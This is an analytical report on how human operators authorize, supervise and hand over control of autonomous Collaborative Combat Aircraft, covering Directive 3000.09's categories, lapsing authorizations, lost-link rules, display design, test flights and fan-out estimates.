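Suppose the operator of the four CCAs nearing the coast can choose among four authorizations, each broader than the one before. The classes in the last column are inferred from the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09.

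| Authorization | What the human fixes | What the software decides | Class under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shot at one track | The target and the number of missiles | When and from where to fire | Semi-autonomous |
| Any of several named tracks | The list of targets | Also which of them to attack, and in what order | Semi-autonomous |
| Any aircraft of one type in an area for ten minutes | A description, a boundary and a time limit | Also whether each aircraft fits the description | Autonomous |
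| Anything hostile | Little beyond the rules of engagement | Also what counts as hostile | Autonomous |

An operator who approves attacks on an aircraft type within an area, rather than on a list of named tracks, is choosing a rule for picking targets, which the software then applies. With a list, every aircraft that the CCA may attack is already on the display, and the operator could point to each one. Nobody can do that for a type in an area, because more aircraft can enter after the operator consents. At 300 meters per second, an aircraft covers 180 kilometers in ten minutes, so one that was far outside the boundary at the moment of consent, and that nobody on the team had detected, can fly in and become a permitted target.

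An operator who authorizes a named list still leaves part of the choice to software. If the list has six tracks and the CCA has two missiles, the software picks which of 15 possible pairs to attack, and that choice matters a good deal to the people in the six aircraft. But the operator has judged each of the six to be a lawful target worth a missile, so a human has accepted all 15 outcomes. If the operator authorizes an aircraft type instead, the software can reach an outcome that nobody considered.

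The opposite objection is that authorizing a type of target within an area can be as good as approving a list of targets. If intelligence shows that only enemy bombers fly in a certain corridor, a commander who authorizes attacks on bombers there knows quite well what the CCA will hit. This is a fair point about risk, since a ten-minute permission over an enemy air base in open war may endanger fewer bystanders than a carelessly approved list. Still, the commander is relying on a forecast that nothing else will enter the corridor and be mistaken for a bomber, rather than on observation of the target.

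Software errors also matter more under a broad authorization. Suppose the software mislabels one in 200 aircraft of other types as the enemy type, and 40 such aircraft cross the area in ten minutes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.995<sup>40</sup>, or about 18 percent. An operator who names a single track exposes only one aircraft to a 0.5 percent chance of error, and may catch the mistake before consenting. These figures are invented, but at any error rate above zero, the chance of a wrong label rises with the number of aircraft exposed.

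An order to attack "anything hostile" leaves more to the CCA's software than an order to attack a particular aircraft type, because hostility is harder to recognize. An engine's radar pattern can reveal an aircraft's type, but whether the aircraft is hostile can depend on what it has just done, whose it is, and what the rules of engagement currently allow. Commanders give crewed fighters orders nearly this broad, but a pilot in each cockpit then chooses the target, whereas no person makes that choice if a CCA receives the same order.

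The directive makes almost the same distinction. It lets a semi-autonomous weapon prioritize among targets that an operator has selected, whether singly or as a "specific target group". The Department of Defense defines such a group as discrete, gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as one example, and excludes general classes of targets and specific types, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft." An operator who authorizes a CCA to attack any Su-35, a Russian fighter, within a boundary has therefore not selected a specific target group, even if the authorization has a time limit.

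The definition of "semi-autonomous" is slightly looser than a test of whether the operator could point to each aircraft. An operator might select a flight of four enemy fighters when the radar has separated only three of them. Because the fourth belongs to the selected flight, the CCA could presumably attack it and remain semi-autonomous, even though the operator has never seen it as a separate track. This seems tolerable while the four fly together, but much less so once they scatter.

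Tan describes such a case on the ground in his Just Security article. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have split up to seek cover by the time the swarm arrives. Tan doubts that the swarm should then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and he notes that the department has not defined how tightly bound a group must be.

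Continuous tracking probably determines whether the operator's authorization still applies. If sensors have followed each tank or fighter without a break since the operator consented, the scattered vehicles are still the ones the operator selected. If the software lost them and later found similar vehicles nearby, it is matching a description. The authorization has then changed from one for a named group to one for a type in an area, and no human has approved the change.

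### When an authorization should end

Even the narrowest authorization depends on the software telling aircraft apart. An operator consents to firing on "track 7", which is the software's estimate of one aircraft's position and motion. When two aircraft cross close together, the software can swap their labels, so that permission to fire on an enemy fighter applies to the other aircraft instead.

Gaps in the track are worse, because the area where the target could be grows with the square of the time. An aircraft that flies at speed *v* and may turn in any direction will be within a circle of area π(*vt*)² after *t* seconds. At 300 meters per second, that is about 28 square kilometers after ten seconds without a track and about 1,000 after a minute. A single aircraft that reappears within the ten-second circle is probably the same one, but the one-minute circle could contain several candidates,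 so the CCA should then refer the decision back to the operator.

A time limit alone is therefore a poor way to end an authorization. Thirty seconds may be too long for a track that has just crossed another, while two minutes may be fine for a bomber that three radars have followed since takeoff. A sensible permission to attack track 7 would lapse at a set time, or earlier if the track broke, the target left the agreed area, it answered a coded query as a friend, or the agreed number of shots had been fired. Limiting the permission to one shot lets a human judge whether the first missile worked, a judgment that an order to "destroy track 7" would leave to the software.

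The directive requires something like this in general terms. The 2012 version called for weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe that matched the intentions of commanders and operators. In 2023 the department added geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints." A weapon that cannot stay within these limits must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. The department sets no limits in seconds or kilometers, and probably could not set any that suited both a torpedo and a fighter. In practice, the designers of the pilot's display will therefore decide much of what an authorization contains, since few pilots will set an expiry time if the display has no field for one.

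### When nobody can reach the aircraft

Jamming, a broken antenna or the loss of a relay aircraft can cut a CCA off from its operator. Contact can also be only partly lost, as when a CCA keeps radio silence to hide its position. The aircraft can still receive an order to hold fire, but the operator gets no confirmation that the order arrived.

A CCA that loses its link can fly home, circle at an agreed point until the link returns, or dodge a missile, none of which requires authorization to fire. If it has not yet received that authorization, the consent rule requires it to hold its fire. The difficult case is a CCA that received authorization before the link failed and has not yet used it.

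Designers could make the authorization depend on the link. The CCA would check for a signal about every second and cancel its permission to fire if the signals stopped. An operator could then withdraw an order until about one signal interval before launch. But an enemy with a strong enough jammer could stop every CCA in range from firing.

The authorization can instead stand when the link drops, until it reaches its own limits. Jamming then helps the enemy less, but the operator can't change the order. Suppose the operator authorizes a shot at track 7, the link drops, and ten seconds later track 7 identifies itself as a friend in reply to an F-22's coded query. The F-22 pilot knows the shot would be a mistake but cannot tell the CCA, which may not have received the reply itself.

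Air forces already accept some of this with missiles, since nobody can reliably call back an AIM-120 for at least part of its flight, which lasted about 45 seconds in the earlier example. A surviving authorization adds a delay before launch. If the authorization lasts 30 seconds, the period when nobody can undo the decision grows from up to 45 seconds to as much as 75. If it lasts ten minutes, that period grows to as much as 645 seconds, about 14 times the missile's flight time.

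A human's authorization can remain in effect after a small drone loses its link to the operator. Tan writes that early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives into its target, could pursue a selected target after losing the connection. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal. Going by these descriptions, losing the link did not undo the operator's choice of target or target group. Tan contrasts these drones with Russia's V2U, which can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without any operator.

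A CCA that loses contact with its operator may also lose track of its target. In the Australian test, the F/A-18F tracked the target and shared the data with the MQ-28. If all the links had failed before launch, the MQ-28 would have had an authorization but might not have had a current track, unless its own sensors could take over. The YFQ-44A's software also received a track, from an undisclosed source. For aircraft that rely on others for tracking data, the question of whether an authorization remains valid after the links fail may arise less often than the debate over it suggests. It will arise more often as CCAs carry better sensors of their own.

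A former Department of Defense rule, issued in 2012, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to plan for "degraded or lost communications". In that event, the weapon was not to select and engage targets that an authorized human operator had not previously selected. The word "previously" implies that a CCA could still attack a target its operator had picked before the link failed.

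The 2023 revision drops the separate rule for lost links, but the change is smaller than it looks because other parts of the text cover most of what it did. The limit on what a semi-autonomous weapon may engage applies whether or not the link works. A setting that let a cut-off CCA pick its own targets would make it an autonomous weapon, which normally needs approval from senior officials. Under the old rule, senior officials could also approve exceptions.

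The difference between the 2012 rule and the 2023 definition may still matter for faults. The 2012 rule specified what the weapon must not do when the link failed, so a tester could cut the link and check. The 2023 definition concerns what a weapon is "intended" to engage, and a CCA that chose new targets only because of a bug in its lost-link code would not be intended to do so. The department now handles that case under its general duty to minimize failures, whose listed causes include jamming and degraded communications. It adds that minimizing failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets", so a CCA does not have to stop engaging targets whenever it loses its link.

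The 2023 wording appears to be the latest public version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the overdue update and yearly reviews of the directive, so an explicit lost-link rule could return, or the remaining limits could loosen.

The Air Force says that an operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". Taken literally, this cannot be true of a CCA that nobody can reach. The Air Force may mean that an operator is always assigned to the aircraft, or that a cut-off CCA keeps following instructions that a human gave it earlier. The second meaning is defensible, but an operator who learns something new cannot change those instructions while the aircraft is cut off. A narrower claim could hold even under jamming: that a CCA fires only at targets a human has picked, and only until the permission expires.

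Under the narrower claim, a CCA that has lost contact with its operator may not shoot back at an attacking enemy fighter unless a human has already named that fighter as a target. It may only turn, dive and head for home. The directive exempts from senior review some weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, but only if they are designed so that an operator can step in, and here the operator cannot.

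## How a mission commander directs crewed and uncrewed aircraft together

A mission commander directs the whole team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft from a cockpit, a command aircraft or the ground. Authorizing shots is a small part of this work. Long before anyone fires, the commander decides where each aircraft should be, which ones may use their radars, how much risk each should take, and when the team should turn for home.

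Commanding the mission is a separate job from flying, although a commander in a single-seat F-22 has to do both at once. It is also separate from operating CCAs, and a team with one commander can have several operators. For example, the commander might fly the lead F-22 while the pilot of a second F-22 controls two of the team's four CCAs. To move that pair farther north, the commander radios the second pilot, who enters the order.

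Commanding a CCA also differs from commanding a human wingman. A wingman told to "cover the north" knows from training to keep clear of an airline route, and can object if the order makes no sense. A CCA's operator can't rely on what "a reasonable person would assume" (Search, 2026, *A Rulebook for Surprises*) and has to state limits that a wingman would take for granted. Each extra CCA also gives the team more missiles without adding a person to decide how to use them, as a wingman would.

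### Delegation by task

A commander directs a CCA by giving it a task. A complete task specifies a place, an action, a time, any constraints (such as a sensor the aircraft must carry), and a preferred tactic (such as saving fuel). For example, a task might be "patrol this box until 14:30, stay above 6,000 meters, and keep your radar off." Planning software works out which aircraft can do the task, calculates routes and timings, and displays a plan. The commander then accepts, changes or cancels the plan.

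Once a plan is under way, small adjustments usually go ahead without another request for approval, whether the plan needed the commander's consent or only allowed a veto. The limits in the original order therefore matter a great deal, because the commander may receive no further requests while the software stays within them.

Armed forces have long used "mission command", in which a leader tells subordinates what to achieve and leaves them to work out how. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, an analysis from about 2024 by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that CCA software will have to work on the same principle and that pilots will need prepared missions they can assign quickly. In one of its scenarios, the leader of two F-35s, each with four CCAs, meets more enemy aircraft than she expected. With one short order, she sends all eight CCAs to jam and harass the enemy patrol while the F-35s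 pull back to reassess.

Tasks are often harder to change than to assign because they depend on each other. Suppose CCA 2 is due to photograph a radar at 10:00, and CCA 3 is due to attack it at 10:05, once the picture has confirmed its position. If the commander then gives CCA 2 an extra search that delays the photograph to 10:07, the attack has to move to 10:12. Planning software can delay the attack automatically, but without it the commander has to remember to do so.

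Researchers in Germany have tried several ways of dividing this work between pilot and software. In one early design, programs aboard up to five drones negotiated which drone would do each part of a team task. Pilots in a simulator lost track of the situation and became complacent. Another design treated the programs aboard four drones as the pilot's equal partners, and pilots found the drones' behavior hard to follow. The researchers then moved the planning into a single program aboard the crewed fighter and showed the pilot the whole plan on a timeline.

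Eight German Air Force pilots, four who flew the Eurofighter and four who flew the Tornado, tested this planner in a simulator. Each pilot led a team of armed drones on missions to find and attack ground targets, with enemy missile sites appearing unexpectedly. In two missions the pilots scheduled every task by hand, and in two others the planner helped. A pilot using the planner could let it schedule a task entirely, choose the drone, choose the task's place in that drone's queue, or set an exact start time.

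The planner saved an average of 0.9 seconds per task compared with manual planning (95 percent confidence interval, 0.28 to 1.62 seconds). This comparison excludes tasks that took more than 20 seconds to assign, most of which were planned manually, so the planner's real advantage was probably larger. However, the statistical test seems to treat more than 400 assignments from only eight people as independent, so the result is less certain than its p-value of 0.006 suggests.

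The planner helped more with tasks that depended on one another, which had caused most of the long delays in manual planning. It may also help pilots correct mistakes faster. When planning by hand, pilots made three errors and took about 180 seconds on average to find and fix each one. With the planner, which flagged conflicts, they made two and took about 20 seconds. Five errors are too few to show much, but the difference makes sense because a pilot without a warning first has to notice that something is wrong.

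When a situation called for several drones to work together, the pilots gave the planner a single team task about 81 percent of the time, and this was 9.5 seconds faster on average than assigning each part themselves. The planner split these team tasks into 105 individual tasks, and the pilots later reassigned nine of them. The planner had given all nine to the crewed fighter, and the three pilots involved did not want to do those tasks themselves.

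The researchers took the nine changes as evidence that pilots can spot and correct the planner's wrong decisions. That seems too generous, because a pilot who would rather send a drone hasn't necessarily found an error. A better test would plant bad plans among good ones and count how many the pilots caught. The simulator also automated most of the flying and radar work, on the assumption that future fighters will too, so these pilots had more attention to spare than an F-22 pilot has today.

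### What the commander sees

In the first American trials, the pilot controlled the drone from a tablet. Michael Atwood, a General Atomics vice president who flew with a tablet, said "it was really hard to fly the airplane", let alone manage its weapons and think about a second aircraft, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. John Clark, who then ran Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, Skunk Works, said touch screens were perhaps the fastest way to start experimenting but warned that they "may not be the end state."

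The mission commander's display has to show at a glance where each CCA is, what it is doing, how much fuel and how many missiles it has, and whether it is waiting for a response from the commander. Showing everything at once would make this information hard to find, so designers have to decide what to leave out.

Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, describe one solution from the German Aerospace Center. Working with fighter pilots, they sorted the facts about a mission plan into five levels, from its overall chance of success down to details such as the state of an engine. The screen always shows the top three levels beside a map, and the pilot can click an icon to open the details underneath. Gray icons mean all is well, yellow icons mean a moderate problem and red icons mean a serious one.

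In the researchers' example, a drone team is attacking an airfield when a missile site appears near the runway. The current plan becomes less likely to succeed, and the icons for drone risk and task assignment turn red. The software offers plans A and B, and the pilot can compare their scores, see on the map which of eight drones would attack which target, and check the timing of each task. One plan might complete more of the mission while another loses fewer drones, and the pilot decides which to use.

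The scores could mislead a hurried pilot, though. In another example, a plan meets 60 percent of its objectives, carries 80 percent risk, and has an overall success rate of 40 percent. The researchers describe the overall rate as the sum of the two measures, but it looks more like the average of 60 percent and the 20 percent left after subtracting the risk from 100. If so, a plan that met every objective at maximum risk and a plan that met none at zero risk would both score 50 percent. A pilot who looked only at the top number could not tell them apart, which is a good reason to keep the other two levels on the screen.

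Ernst and colleagues had not yet tested the interface with fighter pilots when they published. In earlier simulator studies of the same design approach, airline and drone pilots accurately identified abnormal conditions and rated the displays as clear. Those studies concerned the state of the aircraft, which is easier to judge than which of two attack plans to choose.

### Control flights so far

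On October 21, 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger on a hypothetical mission over a Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The Avenger is an older General Atomics jet that often stands in for a CCA. Bolt Flight's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates F-22 and MQ-20 Avenger Manned-Unmanned Teaming* describes a drill with the same two aircraft types and lists orders to fly to waypoints, hold a combat air patrol and engage an airborne threat.

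New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* calls the pilot's role "on-the-loop" because he supervised and could step in without approving every action. The label is fair for the flying, but a reader could easily infer that the Avenger would have fired a real missile if the pilot had said nothing, which doesn't follow.

On December 11, 2025, the Navy tested a mix of real and simulated aircraft at its Point Mugu range in California. Shield AI's Hivemind software flew two real BQM-177As, which are jet-powered target drones. Their leader was a virtual F/A-18, and the two enemy aircraft were also simulated. The F/A-18 ordered the drones to defend patrol areas, and when the enemy aircraft tried to enter, the drones responded in line with their task, Southern Maryland News Net reported. A Navy official said the drones were beyond the visual range of their remote-control operator. The trial tested whether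 a mission leader's orders could reach real aircraft and whether the aircraft would respond sensibly. It did not test whether a pilot could direct them while flying a real fighter, and the news outlet did not report whether a person was controlling the virtual F/A-18.

The YFQ-42A flight that Taylor describes took place in February 2026, lasted more than four hours, and used Sidekick mission software from Collins Aerospace. It showed that the aircraft could take mission-level commands over a long sortie, but it did not show how well a busy pilot could give them.

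In the summer of 2026, crewed fighters flew beside both CCA designs but did not control them (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). In early October, an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A as it maneuvered and performed simulated combat tasks. The Air Force called the pilot an airborne "quarterback", and ExecutiveGov reported that the YFQ-44A received broad instructions and autonomously determined how to carry them out.

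Of these flights, this one came closest to the arrangement the Air Force plans to use, because a pilot flew a real fighter while directing a real CCA. But the service has not disclosed the maneuvers, combat tasks or software, as Airforce Technology noted, so outsiders can't tell which steps needed the pilot's consent. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, writes that the Air Force will use the data for software integration and further testing, which suggests that the service regards the flight as an early trial.

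### Where to hold control

CSIS sees a trade-off between a commander's ability to react quickly to a local surprise, which favors the pilot on the spot, and the ability to concentrate aircraft where the whole campaign needs them, which favors a command center with a wider view. The best place to command from therefore depends on the mission.

The table combines CSIS's options with the tanker, which Search mentions as another place an operator might command a CCA from. The strengths and weaknesses are partly inferred from what each platform does.

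| Where | Main strength | Main weakness | Missions that suit it, according to CSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter | The pilot is close to the fight and sees changes early | The pilot is also flying and fighting | Hunting enemy fighters, attacking air defenses, searching for moving ground targets |
| Command aircraft | A crew with a wide radar picture and no fighter to fly | It is large and has to stay well back | Defending a large area against aircraft and missiles |
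| Tanker | It stays up for hours and has room for a console | It is vulnerable and has no large air-search radar | Not discussed |
| Ground command center | It has the widest view and the most staff | It depends on long links that an enemy can jam | Defending a large area, planned attacks on supply lines |
| Controller with ground troops | This person knows where friendly soldiers are | This person sees only a small part of the battle | Air support close to those troops |

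CSIS reached these conclusions by reasoning through fictional campaigns, so they are hypotheses. It calls for war games and live exercises to settle the question.

The Air Force has chosen the F-22 as the first fighter to direct uncrewed aircraft, although its communications are limited. The jet keeps its radio and sensor emissions very low to stay hidden, and its communications equipment is older than the F-35's. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* reports that these limits have made it hard for the F-22 to communicate fully even with other crewed aircraft. A commander who sends an order every few seconds may give away the aircraft's position. Broad tasks that need few follow-up messages would reduce this risk and the pilot's workload.

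The Air Force is also developing portable ground stations for CCAs. In August 2026, it brought five companies to Springfield, Ohio, to test prototypes of one called the "Command and Control Enclave," according to Air Force Materiel Command. Operators could take a portable station to small airfields with the aircraft and use it to supervise them during takeoff and landing, when a fighter pilot may be far away.

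### How control passes between people

A CCA may need several operators in one flight. A ground crew might launch it, a fighter pilot might direct it in combat, and an operator aboard a command aircraft might bring it home. In the Australian missile test, for example, an operator aboard the E-7A took over the MQ-28 once it was airborne.

Headquarters can also take control of the CCAs to use them elsewhere. In a scenario from CSIS, F-35s and eight CCAs are looking for enemy fighters when headquarters learns that an enemy squadron is about to attack a valuable friendly aircraft hundreds of miles away. Headquarters could send the CCAs to protect it and leave the F-35s to continue at greater risk. That may be the right decision for the campaign, but the F-35 pilots need to know before they turn toward the enemy expecting the CCAs to be with them.

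No US service appears to have published a procedure for passing control of a CCA, but older practice suggests what one would need. In a two-seat aircraft, one pilot says "you have control", the other answers "I have control", and the first confirms it. Reaper crews have also long handed over aircraft. One crew near the runway takes off using a direct radio link, and another, often on a different continent, takes over by satellite.

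To transfer control of a CCA, the current operator would offer it or someone else would request it. The receiving station would check its link to the aircraft and load the aircraft's task, limits, fuel, weapons and any unanswered proposals. Once the new operator accepted, the CCA would follow commands from that station instead of the old one and report the change to both stations.

The CCA's own report of who controls it matters because the F-22 pilot and the command-aircraft operator can disagree about whether control has been transferred. For example, if the operator accepts control but jamming keeps the notice from reaching the pilot, the pilot thinks the CCA is still in the F-22's team. If the CCA accepts commands from only one station at a time and regularly broadcasts which one, every display can show the controlling operator's call sign beside the CCA's symbol. Radio silence makes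 this harder, so a team might agree on transfer times before takeoff and confirm them by voice when it can.

If each operator thinks the other is controlling the CCA, neither will respond to its proposals. A CCA that needs consent to fire will then hold its fire, but one that can fire unless vetoed will shoot, even if both operators would have objected had they known they were responsible for it.

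The F-22 pilot might authorize a CCA to fire one missile at a track, then hand the CCA to someone else before it fires. The new operator may not know why the pilot thought the track was hostile. The safest rule would be for any unused authorization to lapse at the handover, so that the new operator has to look at the evidence before renewing it. This could delay the shot by a few seconds, but pilots could avoid most such delays by not handing over an aircraft that is about to shoot.

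### When the aircraft does something unexpected

Maj. Greg Search was the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, the YFQ-42A. He describes the change from flying to supervising as becoming "something like a dog handler." The software's first task in a live flight was to hold an altitude and airspeed inside an area on the map, which required it to determine which way to turn to stay inside.

The aircraft made what Search calls an inappropriate turn. He stepped in and commanded a heading the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the chance that the aircraft would turn somewhere unexpected and hit another one. An expert on the system was on call throughout, but Search points out that neither the expert nor the controlled conditions will be available in combat.

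Test pilots instinctively stop when a machine surprises them, but Search thinks this instinct can be wrong for CCAs. Ordinary flight software follows written rules, so a surprise usually means a fault. Software that looks for its own solutions, however, may find a good one that the operator had not considered. He calls this behavior both correct and unexpected, and argues that operators should judge surprises on their merits.

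His example is a patrol area that loses one corner because the airspace there becomes unavailable. A human pilot would barely notice the change, but the software might stop following the boundary and cut across the corner to cover more ground. He writes that under current guidance, the Air Force could respond by changing the rules service-wide, amending that aircraft's manual, or doing nothing.

Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for CCAs. Search has reviewed them, but he says no existing guidance explains how an operator can tell whether unexpected behavior is clever or a malfunction. He therefore wants a manual for supervising this kind of software on any aircraft, like the manuals the Air Force already has for missions that many types of aircraft perform, such as flight test and medical evacuation.

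The manual would rate tasks by how hard they are for the software, which may differ from how hard they are for people. A pilot with 20 years in close air support might struggle to switch to stealth bombing. Software trained to support troops inside a rectangular area might adapt to bombing easily but have trouble with an area of another shape. Simulators could map how reliable the software is at each task, expressed as a probability. Operators would also have to ask whether the training conditions matched the real ones, since even software with "ten thousand years of perfect training data" could fail because of a bug in its latest update.

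The rating would also depend on how much attention the operator can spare. Search imagines a fighter pilot who is racing to intercept an enemy and can send the CCA a command only once every five minutes. A task that might need correcting every minute would be riskier for that pilot than for someone at a quiet console, so the manual would rate it as more difficult.

He rejects three alternatives. Senior leaders could tell units how to use CCAs, but he thinks the people who fight with the aircraft should decide what is valuable. Aircraft manuals could tell operators to "expect the unexpected", which is too vague to help. The Pentagon could amend Directive 3000.09, but he thinks a department-wide policy is the wrong place for details about parts of a system.

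Search argues persuasively that operators need something better than instinct. He offers less evidence that surprises will often be useful, since his one example from a live flight was a bad turn and the corner-cutting patrol is hypothetical. He was also right to override the turn without waiting to see whether it was clever, because waiting could have caused a collision. An operator has time to judge a surprising action only if the aircraft has enough empty sky around it or the action is easy to reverse.

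Search also argues that if the Air Force won't let CCAs improvise, it should buy more remotely piloted drones or missiles instead. His argument is more convincing for flying than for firing weapons, because a CCA that chooses its own route but waits for permission to fire is still much more useful than a drone that someone has to steer. Search seems to accept this division, since he expects the software eventually to control the whole flight "except for target selection and weapon employment."

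### An illustration: four CCAs on a defensive patrol

The following mission and its numbers are invented. A commander in an F-22 uses four CCAs to guard a stretch of sea. A command aircraft flies well behind them. The rules of engagement allow attacks on any aircraft that the commander can firmly identify as an enemy, and the commander must consent to each shot.

| Minute | What happens | If the commander does nothing | Mode |
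|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The command aircraft's operator offers control of the four CCAs, and the commander accepts | The other operator keeps them | In the loop |
| 1 | The commander orders a patrol in two pairs inside a marked box, with radar on for CCAs 3 and 4 only. The software proposes two racetracks, and the commander accepts | The CCAs keep circling where they are | In the loop |
| 4 | CCA 3 cuts a corner. The commander sees that it is inside the box and clear of other aircraft, and lets it continue | It continues | On the loop |
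| 6 | CCA 3 detects an unknown aircraft 180 kilometers from the patrol line, approaching at 18 kilometers a minute | The CCAs keep tracking it | On the loop |
| 7 | The software offers two plans: keep all four CCAs in place, or send CCAs 1 and 2 forward to look with infrared sensors. The commander chooses the second and adds a limit of 30 kilometers | All four stay in place | In the loop |
| 9 | CCAs 1 and 2 reach the limit. The software labels the aircraft "probably hostile" | The label stays, but no shot follows | On the loop for the label |
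| 10 | The software proposes one missile from CCA 2. The commander is talking to the command aircraft and does not answer | The proposal lapses after 20 seconds | In the loop |
| 11 | The command aircraft reports that the unknown took off from an enemy base and is using an enemy fighter's radar. The commander authorizes one missile, valid for 60 seconds | No missile leaves | In the loop |
| 11.5 | CCA 2 picks its moment and fires from 51 kilometers away | It fires, because the commander has not canceled | On the loop |
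| 12 | The missile's own radar guides it toward the target | It keeps going | Out of the loop |
| 13 | The track vanishes, and the software reports a probable hit. The commander sends CCA 1 to look | The report stands, but no second missile leaves | On the loop for the report, in the loop for another shot |
| 15 | The commander is low on fuel and offers the CCAs to the command aircraft, whose operator accepts | The commander keeps them | In the loop |

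The 30-kilometer limit at minute 7 gave the commander more time to identify the unknown aircraft and kept CCAs 1 and 2 out of easy reach of an enemy fighter. Without it, the two CCAs could have kept flying toward the aircraft at 15 kilometers a minute and would have met it just before minute 12.

The choice between consent and veto would have mattered at minute 10. With a veto, CCA 2 would have fired 20 seconds after its proposal, from about 72 kilometers, while the commander was still asking what the aircraft was. In this scenario the aircraft was an enemy, so the early shot would have hit a lawful target or, at that range, perhaps missed it. If the command aircraft had reported a friendly fighter with a broken transponder, the warning would have arrived when the missile was already in flight.

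## How many aircraft one person can supervise, and how well

The commander in that patrol had four CCAs and only one unknown aircraft to identify, but let a proposal lapse while talking to someone else. Eight CCAs facing five unknown aircraft would send the same person far more proposals. Engineers use "fan-out" to mean the number of machines one person can direct before some must wait for attention. They have tried to calculate it for more than 20 years, mostly with simulated robots and drones.

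### The fan-out formula

In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built the measure from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably after its user turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the user then needs to get it working well again, including the time to understand the problem and choose a response. While one robot runs unattended, the user can deal with others, so:

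fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose an operator can leave a CCA alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds to check it and give it a new order. The fan-out is 60 ÷ 10 + 1, or seven aircraft. While the first CCA needs nothing, the operator can attend to six others for 10 seconds each and return just in time.

By the same numbers, each aircraft takes 10 seconds of the operator's attention in every 70, or about 14 percent. If flying and fighting the F-22 takes half of a pilot's time, the other half is enough for 3.5 CCAs, not seven. Even an operator with no other job should probably not plan on seven, because that leaves no spare time. Studies of people supervising automated systems have found that performance drops markedly once they are busy more than 70 percent of the time, which here means about five aircraft.

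Neglect time depends on the task as well as the aircraft. An order that stays valid for a minute over a quiet sea may be out of date after 15 seconds in combat. The fan-out is then 15 ÷ 10 + 1, or 2.5, and each CCA takes 40 percent of the operator's attention, so an F-22 pilot who can spare half of their attention can manage one.

People often ask Search, the test pilot who compared his job to a dog handler's, how many drones he can fly at once. He answers that he can fly one if he is landing it with a joystick, and "potentially hundreds" if he is managing patrols in fixed areas. The formula gives similar results. A drone under joystick control has almost no neglect time, so the fan-out is barely above one, while a patrol that needs ten seconds of attention every half hour would allow 180 aircraft.

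Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the point where it needs help. An air force could similarly lengthen the neglect time of its CCAs by keeping them circling well behind the fight. One pilot could then supervise more aircraft, but the aircraft would accomplish little, so a claim about how many CCAs a pilot can control means little unless it specifies the task.

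Civilian drone work, which involves no enemy fire, gives some idea of realistic timings. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality display for supervising fleets of drones, reports operator timings from preliminary trials. Each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds. Relaunching a drone after charging took about 5 seconds, switching to manual control after a collision warning or loss of GPS took 38, and replanning a route took 51. About half of the interactions were relaunches, so these timings imply a fan-out of roughly nine to twelve drones.

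### What waiting does to the number

The original formula assumes an ideal operator. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list its assumptions: vehicles never need help at the same moment, the operator is never idle while one of them needs help, and the operator always turns to the right one. An air battle almost inevitably breaks the first assumption, because a single enemy formation can cause every CCA on the team to need help at once.

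The later version therefore adds the time that a vehicle spends waiting for a human:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each CCA in the first example waits an average of ten seconds, the fan-out drops from seven to 60 ÷ 20 + 1, or four. In the combat example it drops from 2.5 to 1.75.

An aircraft may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs anything. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured both kinds of delay. They had 12 people, nine of them with some piloting experience, supervise four simulated drones attacking air defenses. Each person did one 30-minute session with seven unexpected changes to the plan and another with 13.

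The participants worked in four groups of three, each with a different amount of help. The first group read the schedule as a table of text, and the second saw it as a timeline. The third had the timeline plus warnings about busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. For the fourth, the software armed and fired each drone's weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

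When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waiting times for the harder session into the formula, the predicted maximum fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the group. Problems that participants had failed to notice accounted for 63 percent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Queues contributed much less.

Extra help could also hurt performance. The people who received scheduling suggestions became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they stopped noticing drones that needed attention, and they struggled to control even their four drones. Each group had only three people, so one or two unusual participants could have produced this result, but the same failure is plausible with any cockpit display that keeps suggesting improvements to a plan.

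The group with the veto had the 36 percent drop. The researchers measured how long drones waited, not whether participants stopped the shots they should have stopped, so the drop doesn't show that veto control is better overall. A CCA that fires unless someone objects never has to wait for an answer, so it seems to tolerate more neglect than one that needs consent. If acceptable performance means that a human has judged every shot, this advantage disappears, because judging a shot takes just as long under either mode.

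Trust also affects how many aircraft one person can supervise. At first, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone until they got stuck. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Users saw trouble coming and intervened early, or gave the robots short tasks because they didn't trust them with long ones. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of extra robots leveled off at about eight in one of Olsen and Wood's search tasks, but its own experiments found no such plateau in some tasks.

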